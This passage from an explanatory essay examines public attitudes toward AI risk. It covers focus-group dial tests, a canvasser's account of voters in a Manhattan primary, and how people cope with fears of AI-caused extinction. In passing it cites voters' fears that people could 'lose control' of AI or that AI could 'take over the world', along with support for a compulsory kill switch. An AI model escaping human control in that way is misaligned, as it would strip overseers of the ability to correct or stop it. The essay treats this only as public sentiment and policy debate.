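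Later focus groups suggest the same. In July and August 2026, the American research firm Engagious played messages about AI to conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions. The first round's script cited warnings of catastrophe from Musk, Altman and Amodei, and was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the break-in at Hugging Face. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most participants had never heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and warnings of catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

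Most of them hadn't heard of the break-in, which helps explain why it had so little effect on the polls. But the comparison between the rounds is loose, because Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounds like a Hollywood movie. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or name the client who paid for the work, which was meant to find a persuasive case for regulation.

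In the first round of sessions, participants supported six specific policies, such as government tests of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Their doubts were about enforcement. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or the government to mishandle them, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States accepted, yet most of them favoured a binding international agreement. People like these think something can be done, so low efficacy can't be the only reason they vote on other issues.

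### On the doorstep

A volunteer who canvassed in Manhattan in the spring of 2026 drew a more hopeful conclusion than the message test suggests. The volunteer was campaigning for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who favoured AI safety laws, and had canvassed for about 160 hours for various candidates since 2020. Canvassers normally have to connect the candidate to whatever the voter cares about, but this time about nine in ten of the voters who stopped were willing to have a full conversation about AI. The volunteer concluded that within about six months voters had become surprisingly open to talking about existential risk.

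When others questioned this, the volunteer explained what "open" meant. Voters readily agreed that "we could lose control over it" or that the companies were moving too fast. The volunteer didn't ask them to worry more about extinction than unemployment, and thought people would lose motivation if the conversation were about everyone dying soon. Trippenbach and colleagues agree with the volunteer on that point.

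One critic doubted that voters meant the same thing by "control", and suggested that to most people, losing control of AI means that employers, large companies and governments use it in ways ordinary people can't influence. Mamo's account of what voters told him supports this. Another person said that people ask whether AI will take over the world, but take the threat to their jobs more seriously.

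The volunteer wanted Bores to win, spoke only to people who had stopped, and worked in a district with many graduates. The primary result is also weak evidence of how much voters cared about AI safety, because Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same state AI safety bill. Voters who cared about the issue could have chosen either man. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a supporter of AI regulation who thinks that attacks by an industry-funded group raised Bores from single digits in the polls.

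### Living with the belief

A few people become more preoccupied with extinction than they can bear, such as the content writer who spent her free time looking up experts' estimates. But little systematic evidence shows how often belief in doom causes distress or changes people's plans.

In 2021, Caroline Hickman and her colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change. More than half agreed that humanity was doomed, and over 45% said that their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. Many of those who agreed that humanity was doomed must still have been studying, working and making plans, so agreeing doesn't show that someone has given up.

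Young Americans' gloom about AI is mostly about work. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reports that 27% of 18- to 34-year-olds polled believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. It describes this figure as higher than the real share and a sign of mistrust and fatalism. According to Mills, some young people in Michigan feared taking on debt to learn skills that AI would make useless. A student who drops out for that reason is responding to a danger other than extinction, and might sensibly switch courses instead.

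Someone who expects extinction can work out how much it should change their plans. If the risk is 1% a year, a student starting a three-year degree has a 97% chance of finishing it before any catastrophe. A person saving for retirement in 30 years has a 74% chance (0.99^30) of getting there. That risk reduces the expected value of the savings as much as a 1% annual investment fee would, and few people stop saving because of a fee. At 5% a year, the saver's chance falls to 21%, and saving much less begins to make sense. But savings are also useful to someone who loses their job to AI, which may well happen without any catastrophe.

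People who discuss AI risk online disagree about how to live with it. One commenter, who used to work with hospice patients, noticed that the calmest patients were usually those who had fully accepted that they were dying. The commenter thought that people who expect an AI catastrophe could reasonably do something similar, for example by putting family before career for a while. However, such people lack the reliable prognosis that a hospice patient has.

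The person they were answering preferred a comparison with nuclear war. Americans and Russians have lived for decades with the possibility of dying at a moment's notice. In this person's view, they perhaps should have done more for disarmament, but they were right not to spend every day in fear. A third person objected that this attitude led people to assume a nuclear war would either not happen or kill everyone, so they neglected cheap preparations, such as larger food stocks, that could have saved many lives.

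The objection is to neglecting precautions, but a person can support a treaty while staying calm and rarely thinking about extinction. It would probably help someone in the content writer's position to stop collecting estimates. If the fear keeps someone from sleeping or working, a doctor or therapist can treat it without first deciding whether AI is dangerous.
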